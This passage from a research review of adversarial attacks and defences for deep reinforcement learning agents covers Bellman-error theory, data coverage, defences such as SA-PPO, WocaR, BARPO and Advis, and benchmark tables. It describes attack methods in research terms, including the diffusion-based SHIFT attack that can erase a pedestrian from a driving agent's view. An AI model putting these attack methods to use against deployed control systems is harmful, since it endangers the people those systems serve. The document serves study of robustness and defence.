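However, adding the same constant to both actions' values never changes the greedy action. The proof therefore shows that the learned values can be badly wrong, but the Q-function it uses is no easier to attack than Q*. Swapping the two values between the stops, as in the 21-stop example, does make the Q-function easier to attack.

Li and colleagues concede in a remark that the weighted maximum is "not a good choice" for such distributions. They use it anyway, because a practical algorithm can only learn from the states it samples.

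### When the observation is not a state at all

Each pixel in a digital image takes one of 256 values, so the possible inputs are separate points and have no density in the theorem's sense. We could instead treat them as a finite set and require each one to have positive probability, but almost none of the 256^28224 possible inputs to the Atari network ever appear in a game.

Robots with continuous sensor readings can fail the condition too. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) studied which states an agent can reach while gradient training changes its policy. They proved that, under certain conditions, these states lie on a surface whose dimension grows at most in proportion to the number of action components, regardless of how many numbers describe the state. If the surface has fewer dimensions than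 the state space, it has zero volume there, so the visitation density cannot be positive throughout the state space. The proof covers deterministic environments and very wide two-layer networks, and noise in the actions could take an agent off the surface. Measurements in four simulated robot environments agreed with the limit.

More exploration could in principle cover the states the agent has missed, but some observations don't correspond to any state. Suppose the agent on the line is a machine that can stop only at 21 notches. The sensor can still return a reading between notches, such as 0.05, and the network still outputs Q-values for it. The altered Q-function now satisfies the Bellman equation at every state, but the adversary still reduces the return to −0.53.

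An attacked game screen is usually an image that the game never draws, even when the attack is a gradient-sign perturbation of only 1/255. The Bellman equation needs a reward and a next state for each action, and the game defines neither for such an image. The Bellman error is therefore undefined there, whichever norm is used.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every observation the adversary shows is itself a state. This fits a position sensor whose false reading is a place where the robot could be. To apply the theory to pixels, someone first has to decide how the environment would behave if an altered picture were a state. The natural choice is to treat the altered picture ŝ like the screen s it came from:

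Q(ŝ,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

A Q-function that satisfies this equation for every ŝ within the radius gives the altered picture the same values as the original, so the attack has no effect. The rule is consistent as long as no altered picture could have come from two screens with different values. For an error of 1/255, this condition is easy to meet, because two screens with the ball in different places usually differ by far more than 2/255 at some pixels. But ordinary training never imposes the equation, because its data contain only unaltered screens.

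The smoothness condition still applies here, because it requires accurate values at the true state but doesn't require the Bellman equation to hold at the observed one. In the linear example with 28,224 pixels, the two actions' weights differed by 0.01 at each pixel, or 282 in total. That total would have to be below 255 to guarantee that an error of 1/255 at every pixel couldn't change the preferred action when the action gap is 1. The adversary succeeds because the gap changes slightly too fast in one direction, along which the states in the game never vary.

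### Wrong values that fit the data exactly

On the line, the learned values at the visited stops were at least correct, but only because the data contained every state-action pair that could follow another. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the value error at a state-action pair equals 1/(1−γ) times the average Bellman error over the pairs the policy goes on to visit. The value is therefore exact if the Bellman error is zero on all of those pairs. But if even one is missing from the data, infinitely many wrong Q-functions can have zero Bellman error on the pairs that remain.

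Suppose the heater's log contains only hours in which the controller heated a cold room. In every entry, the reward is −1 and the room becomes warm. No entry starts with a warm room, so the only Bellman equation for the log is Q(cold, heat) = −1 + 0.5 × W, where W is the value of the warm room. The correct solution is W = 2.8 and Q(cold, heat) = 0.4, but W = 10 and Q(cold, heat) = 4 fit the log just as well, as does any other pair that satisfies the equation. So the log isn't enough to determine whether heating a cold room is better than leaving it cold.

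Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using expert policies for five simulated robots. They collected data with each expert policy and with noisy versions of it, then trained networks to predict the expert's return. At a noise level of 0.5, the data-gathering policy took a random action half the time and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to its actions, which range from −1 to 1. The simulators are deterministic, so the temporal-difference error on each transition equals the Bellman error.

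Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the equation to reduce the squared Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation, like DQN, computes the right-hand side with earlier weights and adjusts only the left. Each cell of the table gives the mean squared Bellman error, then the average value error as a percentage of the average true value.

| Robot | Direct minimisation, expert data | Direct minimisation, noise 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation, noise 0.5 |
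|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.96; 3% | 0.09; 50% | 144; 25% |
| Hopper | 0.17; 8% | 0.23; 63% | 170; 22% |
| Walker2d | under 0.01; under 1% | 0.26; 43% | 35; 21% |
| Ant | 2.54; 16% | 0.35; 56% | 343; 30% |
| Humanoid | 1.11; 6% | 0.07; 63% | 484; 10% |

On HalfCheetah, direct minimisation had a Bellman error ten times lower on the noisy data than on the expert data, but its predictions were off by half the true value, compared with 3% on the expert data. On the same noisy data, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error more than a thousand times higher than direct minimisation, but only half the value error. Even at the lowest noise level, 0.1, direct minimisation had a value error between 36% and 81%.

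The Bellman equation for the expert uses the value of the expert's own action in each next state. The noisy data contain a greater variety of actions, but because of the added noise they almost never include exactly that one. Minimising the Bellman error directly can therefore set this value to whatever makes the two sides of the equation agree. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the value fixed during each update, so the network has to estimate it by generalising from similar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that fitted Q-evaluation works when the network generalises well during training, which the Bellman equation does not ensure.

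A low Bellman error can also be misleading when no transition is missing, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. With γ at 0.99, values that are all 1 too high have a Bellman error of only 0.01, while values that are randomly 1 too high or too low have a Bellman error of about 1. Fujimoto and colleagues saw this cancellation when they trained networks on a single HalfCheetah run of 1,000 steps. The two methods based on the Bellman equation produced value errors of similar size and sign at neighbouring steps, which kept the Bellman error low. Errors at neighbouring steps were much less correlated for a third method, which fits the observed returns.

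On a million transitions from the expert policy itself, directly minimising the Bellman error gave the lowest Bellman error of the three methods but usually the highest value error. Among networks trained by the same method on such data, the two errors were strongly correlated. So the Bellman error can work as a training objective when the data come from the policy being evaluated, but it is a poor way to compare networks trained by different methods.

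None of these experiments involved an attack. A bias shared by all actions would not make an agent easier to fool. But if two actions lead to different regions and the network overvalues only one region, the bias can change the agent's choice even when its observations are correct.

### What coverage guarantees

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded transitions, without new interaction, so missing data is its central problem. The usual remedy is a coverage condition, often called concentrability, which limits how much more often a policy visits any state-action pair than that pair appears in the data.

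Suppose the optimal heater policy spends 0.6 of its discounted time heating a cold room and 0.4 with the heater off in a warm one, and that these two state-action pairs make up 0.3 and 0.1 of the log. The ratios of policy time to log share are 2 and 4, and the concentrability coefficient is the larger ratio, 4. The mean squared Bellman error along the policy's path is therefore at most 4 times that on the log. If it is 0.0025 on the log, it is at most 0.01 on the path, so the average absolute error there is at most 0.1. Dividing this by 1 − γ = 0.5 shows that the predicted return is off by at most 0.2. If the log had no entries for the warm room, the coefficient would be infinite.

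*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an introduction to the theory, distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data cover every policy under consideration, from single-policy coverage, where they need to cover only one good policy. Single-policy coverage is much easier to achieve, but the learner must then avoid policies that look good only because the data contain little information about them.

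Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each candidate policy, the learner keeps every Q-function whose estimated Bellman error on the data is below a threshold. It scores the policy by the lowest return that any of these Q-functions predicts from the starting state, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

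In a random environment, the mean squared temporal-difference error can be positive even when the Bellman error is zero. With the exact heater values, for example, the temporal-difference errors in a warm room are +0.6 and −0.6, so their mean square is 0.36. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest mean square that any function in their class can achieve against the same targets. Here that is also 0.36, so the estimate is correctly zero.

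Suppose the heater's log includes both actions in a cold room but has no data from a warm one, and the room starts cold. Rewards lie between −1 and 2, so every value lies between −2 and 4. Never heating earns exactly 0, while heating earns −1 + 0.5 × W, which could be anything from −2 to 1. The pessimistic learner therefore never heats, and misses the true optimum of 0.4. If the log also includes enough hours with the heater off in a warm room, the equations determine W, and the learner heats.

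The learned policy's return is close to optimal if the data cover an optimal policy and the class of Q-functions can represent both the policies' values and the right-hand sides of their Bellman equations. The shortfall is at most of order V/(1−γ) × √(C/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, where V is the largest possible value, C the coverage coefficient and n the number of transitions. Xie and colleagues define C through the Bellman errors of the functions in the class, so it can be smaller than the largest ratio of frequencies if those functions generalise well. If a known policy collected the data, the learned policy is also guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy.

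The method in this form requires searching over all candidate policies. A practical version has a weaker guarantee, in which ten times as much data reduces the bound by 37% instead of 68%. The idea is still used, for instance as the backbone algorithm of *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns offline from preferences.

### Why the guarantee stops at natural return

All these bounds concern the natural return, meaning the return when the policy receives the true state at every step. "Pessimism" here refers to uncertainty about the value function. The bounds depend only on what the policy does in the states it visits when it observes them correctly.

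Suppose the data from the 21-stop line contain all 42 state-action pairs equally often, and the class of Q-functions includes both Q* and the altered version. Both have zero Bellman error on the data and predict a return of 6.51 from the start. Their greedy policies both earn that return, so both are optimal by the standard of Xie and colleagues' theorem. Under attack, one policy still earns 6.51, while the other earns −0.53. More data from the same 21 stops would not distinguish the two Q-functions.

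Single-policy coverage also fails once an attack begins. If the log contains only optimal runs from 0.1, the agent steps right at 0.1, 0.2 and so on in every run. The adversary's first false observation sends the agent left to zero, a state that is not in the log. A policy combined with an adversary behaves like another ordinary policy, so the data would have to cover that policy's path too. All-policy coverage provides that coverage if the set of policies includes every such combination.

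When the data cover the attacked paths, we can use them to find the problem. On the line, we can feed the policy every observation within 0.05 of each stop, note which actions it takes, and look up the resulting rewards and next positions in the log. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy under its strongest adversary then gives −0.53, without our having to run an attack. Ordinary training omits this calculation, and images have far too many possible observations to check one by one. A defence therefore has to search for damaging observations or bound their effect.

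## How do defences work, and do they cost reward?

Li and colleagues' analysis led them to a defence called CAR-DQN, which trains a DQN agent on the worst-case Bellman error instead of the average. It is one of many defences. In 2017 two teams tried adding attacked states to DQN's replay memory, but according to Li and colleagues this made agents only a little more robust. Later methods add a term to the training loss, change the experience the agent learns from, or restrict the network itself. They also make different assumptions about the states near the true one. Robustness need not reduce reward if one action suits all of those states, but it may if neighbouring states need different actions.

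### Penalties on a change of action

Zhang and colleagues introduced two penalties along with the SA-MDP in 2020. SA-DQN, the version for Q-functions, uses the observation within the perturbation radius that most favours another action over the one with the highest Q-value in the true state. Suppose "left" has a Q-value of 10 and "right" has 9 in the true state, but at that observation "left" has 9.4 and "right" has 9.5. The loss then includes the difference of 0.1, and training reduces it until "left" leads by a set margin at that observation too.

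SA-PPO penalises the largest KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities in the true state and at any observation within the radius. The MAD attack searches for the observation that maximises this divergence. For example, if the policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an observation error can move the mean by 0.2, the penalty is 0.2²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.08.

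The penalty's search, like MAD's, needs some random noise to get started. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the original code multiplied this noise by an extra factor of the step size. Training begins with a tiny radius and therefore tiny steps, so the noise was almost zero and the search barely moved from its starting point. Most later defences built on this code and had the same error.

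The penalties are based on the assumption that the same action is right throughout the radius. They do not depend on reward, so they do not measure whether the shared action is a good one. For the car that needs 20 metres to stop in front of a wall, a policy that never brakes and a policy that always brakes both have a penalty of zero, so only the ordinary part of the loss can favour one over the other.

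### Provable bounds on the output

RADIAL (2021) replaces the search with limits that the network's output cannot exceed. One way to compute them is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes 2x − 3y and each input can be off by 0.1, its output can be off by at most 0.5. The limits always hold, but they can be loose. With x and y between −1 and 1, the units x + y and x − y each lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. The sum is actually 2x, which stays between −2 and 2.

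For PPO, RADIAL puts these limits into the usual objective. If an action turned out well and an observation error could lower its probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the loss uses 0.4. If an action turned out badly, the loss uses the highest probability an error could give it. An error that makes a good action more likely therefore adds no penalty, whereas SA-PPO penalises any change.

RADIAL still evaluates each decision separately, by its ordinary advantage, so like a critic-based attack, it gives no weight to errors that push the car away from the middle of the road.

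### Allowing for later attacks

WocaR, from 2022, trains a second Q-function to predict the return under attack. Its target for each transition is

r(s,a) + γ min over â of Q(s′,â)

where the minimum covers every action that an observation error could make the policy take in the next state s′. This approximates the Bellman equation for a fixed policy under its strongest adversary, which gave the car a value of 2.71 in the middle of the road. Output bounds determine which actions to include, so WocaR does not have to run an attack. The policy then learns to favour actions with a high worst-case value.

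WocaR also includes SA-PPO's penalty, weighted by how much reward a wrong action could lose. The weight is the state's ordinary value minus the lowest worst-case Q-value of any action there. For the fully vulnerable car, the weight is 9 at the edge, 8.1 one step further in and 7.3 in the middle, so the penalty is strongest at the edge but does not disappear elsewhere. Andam and colleagues found that the published code left these weights out. The code also computed the bounds for a radius of 0.01 on every robot, well below the radii in the tests.

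ATLA trains the agent against a learned adversary instead. SA-ATLA, from 2021, trains the SA-RL adversary against the current policy, then updates the policy on the attacked experience, and repeats. PA-ATLA, from 2022, does the same with the PA-AD adversary. Neither assumes that nearby states share a best action, because the agent learns whatever earns the most reward under the attacks it meets. The agent may still be vulnerable to attacks its training adversary never found.

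Training a second agent also takes time. In tests by Andam and colleagues on HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long as ordinary PPO, and SA-ATLA took 2.1 times as long. WocaR, RADIAL and SA took about twice as long as PPO.

### Smoother networks and hedged actions

If a network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, an observation error of ε changes each output by at most Lε, so it can't reverse a learned action gap of more than 2Lε. Nie and colleagues built such a policy network for discrete actions in 2024. The limit comes from the network's structure, so it also applies to images that never appear in the game, and training needs no adversary.

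This restriction is mild for game screens, because screens that require different actions usually differ a lot at some pixels, and even a fairly smooth network can distinguish them. It matters more for position readings, where a difference of half a metre may require a different action. Near the point where the best action changes, a smooth network must give the two actions similar values, so a small error can reverse their order.

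Belief-based defences deal with this case directly. Sun and Zheng's agent keeps a set of possible true states and takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the error could be half a metre, the agent would brake at a reading of 20.5 metres, because the car might be only 20 metres from the wall. If the reading was correct, it has braked half a metre early and lost a small amount of natural return. No training method can avoid this loss unless earlier readings rule out the shorter distance.

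In 2025, Belaire and colleagues proposed a related defence called adversarial counterfactual error. It uses beliefs about the true state to balance natural return against the gap between returns with and without an attack. It requires two extra networks, one to estimate this gap and one to predict rewards in neighbouring states. Andam and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because it had not converged after two million training steps, though a longer run or different settings might have helped.

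### The measured cost

Zhang and colleagues' three-state ring example suggested that robustness and reward conflict. Li and colleagues' 2024 theorem shows that the same policy can be optimal for both if the adversary can't make a state look like one with a different best action. Even then, this helps only if training can find that policy.

In December 2025 Li and colleagues tested this by training PPO agents with standard training, which maximises natural return, and with adversarial training, which maximises return against the strongest adversary the algorithm can find. They also trained agents with three earlier defences. The first number in each cell is the natural return and the second is the lowest return under any of six attacks.

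| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Against the strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

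On HalfCheetah, adversarial training raised the lowest attacked return from −213 to 1,079 but reduced the natural return from 5,048 to 1,412. On Ant, the adversarially trained agent lost only 4% of its return under attack, but its natural return was less than a third of the standard agent's.

SA-PPO had a higher natural return and a higher attacked return than adversarial training on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Adversarial training therefore lost much of its reward without becoming more robust as a result, which suggests that it ended up at poor policies when better ones existed.

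### Where adversarial training gets stuck

Gradient training stops making progress at a stationary policy, where small changes to the network's parameters no longer improve the objective. Such a policy can be far from the best one. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training approaches a stationary policy at the same rate as standard training, apart from an error that depends on how close the adversary is to the strongest one. Their proof assumes the adversary's search problem is strongly convex within the radius, so it has a single lowest point, but neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption.

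They argue that the two methods reach different stationary policies because the adversary changes the shape of the objective. The attacked return is never above the natural return, and it is only slightly lower for a robust policy but far lower for a vulnerable one. If every path from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through vulnerable policies, the adversary lowers the return of those policies so much that training cannot get past them.

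For example, a robot on an errand comes to door 1. Turning left there ends the errand with a reward of 1, and turning right leads to door 2, where turning right earns 3 and turning left earns 0 (with no discounting). Right is best at both doors, so even the restricted adversary of the ISA-MDP may make either door look like the other.

The initial policy turns left at both doors and earns 1. Without an attack, it can first change to right at door 2, which doesn't affect the return because the robot never gets there. It can then change to right at door 1, which raises the return to 3. Under attack, the first change lowers the return from 1 to 0, because the adversary can then make the robot turn right at door 1 and left at door 2. The policy can only improve its return under attack by changing both actions together.

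Changing them gradually does not help. If the policy turns right with probability m at both doors, it earns 1 − m + 3m², which is below 1 until m reaches one third. The reward under attack also falls below 1 on every other path from the first policy to the best one. Standard training doesn't encourage the first step either, because that step leaves the reward unchanged, but it won't reverse the step if it happens by chance.

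Li and colleagues analyse a problem of the same size, with two states and two actions. Training from about a third of the initial policies ended at a stationary policy with a low value. They also prove that in some problems, removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies into two pieces, so training within the set can get from one piece to the other only through that policy.

These examples show that such traps exist, and falling into them during training could explain the robots' low returns. But the returns could also be low because a very strong adversary leaves the agent too little reward to learn from.

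### BARPO's weaker adversary

Li and colleagues' method, BARPO, has two levels. The inner level finds the observation within the radius that most changes the policy's action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The outer level improves the policy's return when it acts on that observation. SA-PPO uses the same divergence as a penalty while its agent acts on correct observations, whereas a BARPO agent acts on the false ones and learns from the resulting rewards.

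At the two doors, this adversary swaps the images whenever the policy treats them differently, even if the swap does no harm. The policy can therefore start turning right when it sees the image of door 1, which now appears only at door 2, without losing any reward. It can then do the same for the other image and earn 3. The valley is gone because the adversary no longer picks the most damaging observation.

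The agent also trains against an adversary that may miss serious attacks. Li and colleagues defend the choice with a bound. If an adversary takes gradient steps to reduce the return and causes only a small KL divergence, the damage is at least a certain multiple of that divergence. The bound does not imply that the observation with the largest divergence does the most damage. On Walker2d, the MAD attack, which uses the same criterion, barely reduced the undefended agent's return, while PA-AD removed most of it.

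In practice BARPO also adds the ordinary PPO objective to the loss. We compare four versions to see what each part contributes. We again give the natural return and the lowest return under attack, rounded to the nearest hundred. We calculated some of these returns from the percentage changes that Li and colleagues report.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
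| Strongest adversary | 2,100 / 1,000 | 2,100 / 1,300 | 1,400 / 1,100 | 1,700 / 1,600 |
| Strongest adversary, with ordinary objective | 3,700 / 1,100 | 4,200 / 2,500 | 5,000 / 1,100 | 5,400 / 1,200 |
| BARPO without ordinary objective | 3,700 / 1,000 | 4,300 / 3,500 | 3,600 / 3,300 | 3,600 / 2,700 |
| BARPO | 3,700 / 1,300 | 4,700 / 2,700 | 4,800 / 3,200 | 5,000 / 2,800 |

Adding the ordinary objective to training against the strongest adversary was enough to restore the natural return on HalfCheetah and Ant, but it did not raise the attacked return on either robot. The weaker adversary raised the attacked return, roughly tripling it on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, the ordinary objective raised BARPO's natural return but lowered its attacked return from about 3,500 to 2,700, so some trade-off between the two remains.

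BARPO's lowest return under attack was higher than those of SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR on all four robots. It exceeded the best of the three by 4% on Hopper, 154% on Walker2d, 40% on HalfCheetah and 20% on Ant. Without an attack, BARPO's return was higher than standard PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, but 4% lower on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant.

The agents therefore lose little reward when they aren't attacked, but they are still far from the ideal of losing nothing under attack. The worst attack removed between 34% and 64% of BARPO's return, depending on the robot. It is unclear how much of that loss better training could recover. The theorem about a shared optimum doesn't settle this, because it doesn't cover robots with a continuous range of actions.

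### Attacks that leave enough reward

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the adversary in a different way. They argue that no single radius can suit every state. An agent in an open area may recover from a large observation error, but the same error on a narrow bridge can make crossing impossible, leaving the agent nothing to learn from.

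Their method limits how much an attack can lower the best achievable return. Suppose that from some state an agent could get a return of 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, and that a parameter α is 0.6. A policy that has adapted to the attack must then still be able to get at least 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68. The attack can't lower this return at all when α is 1, and it can be as strong as the radius allows when α is 0.

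The best adapted policy isn't known during training, so the method uses a slightly older copy of the current policy. A learned Q-function predicts this copy's return for attacks of different sizes. At each step, the algorithm tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that satisfies the limit. It then draws the actual size at random, so that most attacks are within the limit and a few exceed it.

The parameter α also determines how much natural return the agent will give up for robustness. For example, a risky route might earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, while a safe route earns 90 and 50. If the attack uses its whole allowance, then at α = 0.6 the risky route earns 68 and the safe one 74, so the agent learns to take the safe route. At α = 0.8 they earn 84 and 82, so it takes the risky one. In general, the agent prefers the safer route only if the gain in worst-case return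 exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss of natural return, which is 1.5 times at α = 0.6 and four times at α = 0.8.

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy together with a Q-function. They took a trained agent and trained it for another 30 million steps under attack, with three runs per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with one fixed attack size did well mainly at that size. Training with random sizes made agents more broadly robust, but the agent with α = 0.6 got more reward under attack and kept more of its natural return.

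The evidence is limited to one robot and three runs. The attacks were random errors or single gradient steps, and the finished agents weren't tested against an adversary trained to plan its attacks. The results still support the idea that adjusting the attack to the state during training can reduce the loss of reward, but we can't compare them with BARPO's scores.

### Attacked return from ordinary experience

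Adversarial importance sampling, or Advis, estimates the return under attack without running any attacked episodes. Andam and colleagues run the ordinary policy and reweight the resulting episodes. Suppose an agent takes a good action 80% of the time and earns 10, and otherwise takes a bad action and earns 0, so its natural return is 8. If output bounds show that an observation error could lower the good action's probability to 0.5, each good episode gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Eight good episodes out of ten then give an estimate of (8 × 0.625 × 10)/10 = 5, which is what the agent would earn on average under that attack.

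The weight of a longer episode is the product of the weights of all its actions. After 20 good actions, it is 0.625²⁰, or about 0.00008. But a run of bad actions can have a very large weight, so a few episodes may dominate the estimate. Advis therefore increases the radius gradually during training, uses less variable estimators and works with short stretches of each episode. Shorter stretches make the estimate more stable but give errors less time to build up. Training can either maximise the estimated return under attack or penalise its difference from the natural return. No version was best on every robot.

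The worst-case probabilities come from RADIAL's formula, which lowers the probability of actions with a positive advantage and raises the rest, so Advis estimates the long-run effect of an adversary that doesn't plan ahead. With continuous actions, the formula uses a different shift of the policy's mean for each recorded action. The results don't form a single probability distribution, so the estimate is only a guide to the true worst case.

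Andam and colleagues compared Advis with five earlier methods, using 2,328 trained attackers per agent. Each cell again gives the natural return and the lowest return under attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
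| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three robots, although its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was only 2%. With similar batch sizes, it took about 1.4 times as long to train as PPO, less than any other defence. Its advantage on Walker2d shrank quickly at larger radii. Under Robust Sarsa, its return fell from 3,190 at a radius of 0.05 to 910 at 0.1.

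The loss of natural return is clear here. On Hopper, Advis earned the least of any method when observations were correct. On Walker2d, WocaR had the highest natural return and the lowest return under attack. However, Andam and colleagues discarded agents with poor natural return, then chose each method's settings for return under attack. Other settings might have kept more natural return but given up some robustness.

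WocaR's result on HalfCheetah also differs sharply from the 2,270 that Li and colleagues measured. One possible reason is that Andam and colleagues tested each method without SA's penalty, which earlier work had added and which may have provided much of WocaR's robustness. They did not test BARPO, which had kept the natural return on Hopper and Walker2d at or above standard PPO's.

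## How far can a reported robustness score be trusted?

A robustness score is usually the lowest return that a policy earned under a list of attacks. An attack outside the list might do more damage, so the score is only an upper bound on the return under the strongest adversary. If every listed attack fails, the score stays high, but the policy may still be vulnerable. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the return under any adversary within stated limits, but it may be far below the true worst case.

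For the car that starts in the middle of the road, the true worst-case return is 2.71. A critic-based attack that never gets the car to the edge leaves its return at 10, and a proof that covers only the first second guarantees a return of at least 1. These two results alone show only that the worst case is between 1 and 10, and narrowing that range would require a better attack or a better proof.

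### Attacks on defended agents

SA-DQN and RADIAL train game-playing agents to resist tiny changes in each pixel. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested such agents with ordinary changes to the picture: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a slight change of perspective, and small rotations and shifts. None of these requires knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz measured impact as the loss of return divided by the largest possible loss in the game, so an impact of 1 means the agent lost as much return as it could.

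In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees had an impact of at least 0.99 on the SA-DQN agent, the RADIAL agent and an undefended agent. In Pong, a shift of one or two pixels in each direction had an impact of 1 on all three. The clearest exception was blur in BankHeist, which had an impact of 0.003 on the SA-DQN agent and about 0.98 on the other two.

Korkmaz concluded that these defences make agents less robust than ordinary training does. The results above are too close together to show this, but when Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes, a brightness shift between 3.1 and 20 ruined the defended agents and hardly affected the ordinary ones. This does not contradict the defences' guarantees, which cover only small changes in pixel values. Rotating an 84-by-84 picture by 1.4 degrees moves its corners by about 1.5 pixels, which can turn a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white. That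 change is 255 times the largest one covered by a guarantee with a radius of 1/255.

A defended agent can also have an undiscovered weakness within the radius it trained for. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, kept the usual requirement that the error stay within ε at every step, and also limited how much it may change from one step to the next, usually to ε/5. With ε at 0.15, the error then needs ten steps to swing from 0.15 to −0.15. They wanted more realistic attacks, since wind tends to keep blowing the same way.

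An ordinary attacker can do everything this restricted attacker can, so its best attack must do at least as much damage. But loosening the second limit beyond 0.02 increased the return of a WocaR-PPO agent. The less restricted attackers had therefore missed stronger attacks available to them, probably because they had more options to search.

Liang and colleagues' own defence, GRAD, trains a growing population of agents and attackers against mixtures of each other. Under the restricted attack, it earned 45% more reward on average than the best earlier defence on five simulated robots. Unlike WocaR, GRAD had trained against attackers of this kind.

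### An attack that changes what the picture shows

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped the limit on pixel changes. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They trained the model on normal play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions.

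Two additional signals guide how the attack changes the picture. One is the objective of a critic-based attack. The other keeps the picture realistic and comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds normal frames and makes larger errors on unnatural ones.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true recent frames, so most of the scene stays correct. If a car is approaching a crosswalk, for example, SHIFT-O can remove a pedestrian on the crosswalk from the picture. SHIFT-I continues from the frames the agent has seen, including the false ones, so it can build an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. Both versions assume a powerful attacker who sees the true state at every step and has the agent's policy, details of its defences and a clean copy of the environment.

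The table gives average returns over 10 runs, first for SHIFT-O and then for SHIFT-I, with an attack at every step. DMBP and DP-DQN are defences that also use diffusion models, in their case to remove the attacker's changes from the picture. DP-DQN comes from Sun and Zheng's work on belief-based agents.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without an attack | 21 | 34.1 | 13,500 | 40.3 |
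| DQN | −21 / −21 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 0 / 0 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 480 / 0 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 / −21 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 120 / 0 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 1,100 / 260 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 220 / 0 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 240 / 0 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Every agent lost nearly every point in Pong under at least one version of the attack. CAR-DQN did worse than SA-DQN in Freeway and in the driving simulator, but better in RoadRunner. The agents saw one frame at a time instead of four, and some played poorly even without an attack. The undefended RoadRunner agent, for example, scored 13,500, about a third of what Li and colleagues' agent scored.

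Older attacks lowered DP-DQN's return in Freeway much less than SHIFT did. The return was 29.0 under PGD, even at 15/255, and 27.2 under a one-degree rotation, compared with 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT-O did more damage than the rotation even though it changed the agent's action on fewer steps (23% versus 27%). Two detectors designed to find unusual jumps between frames caught PGD at 15/255 but missed both versions of SHIFT.

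SHIFT breaks the assumption that the observation stays within a small radius of the true state. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN all train within such a radius, where the ball and the traffic stay in the same places. When SHIFT removes a pedestrian from the image, an agent that drives on is responding correctly to what it observes. DMBP and DP-DQN try to recover the true image from a damaged one, but a realistic image of an empty crosswalk has no visible damage to repair. The theorem that the greedy policy for Q* is robust still holds, because it assumes the adversary cannot show a state with a different best action.

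A policy may have no good defence against an attacker who controls its entire observation, as in the three-state ring. A low score under SHIFT-I may therefore be due as much to the attacker's power as to any fault in training.

Even these scores are only upper bounds on the return a policy would keep under the strongest attack. In Freeway, SHIFT-I left DMBP with a return of 19.2 when it attacked at every step, but 13.8 when it attacked on at most 15% of steps. An attacker allowed to act at every step could also choose to act on only 15% of them, so 19.2 overstates the return DMBP would keep against the strongest such attacker.

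### Certificates for single actions

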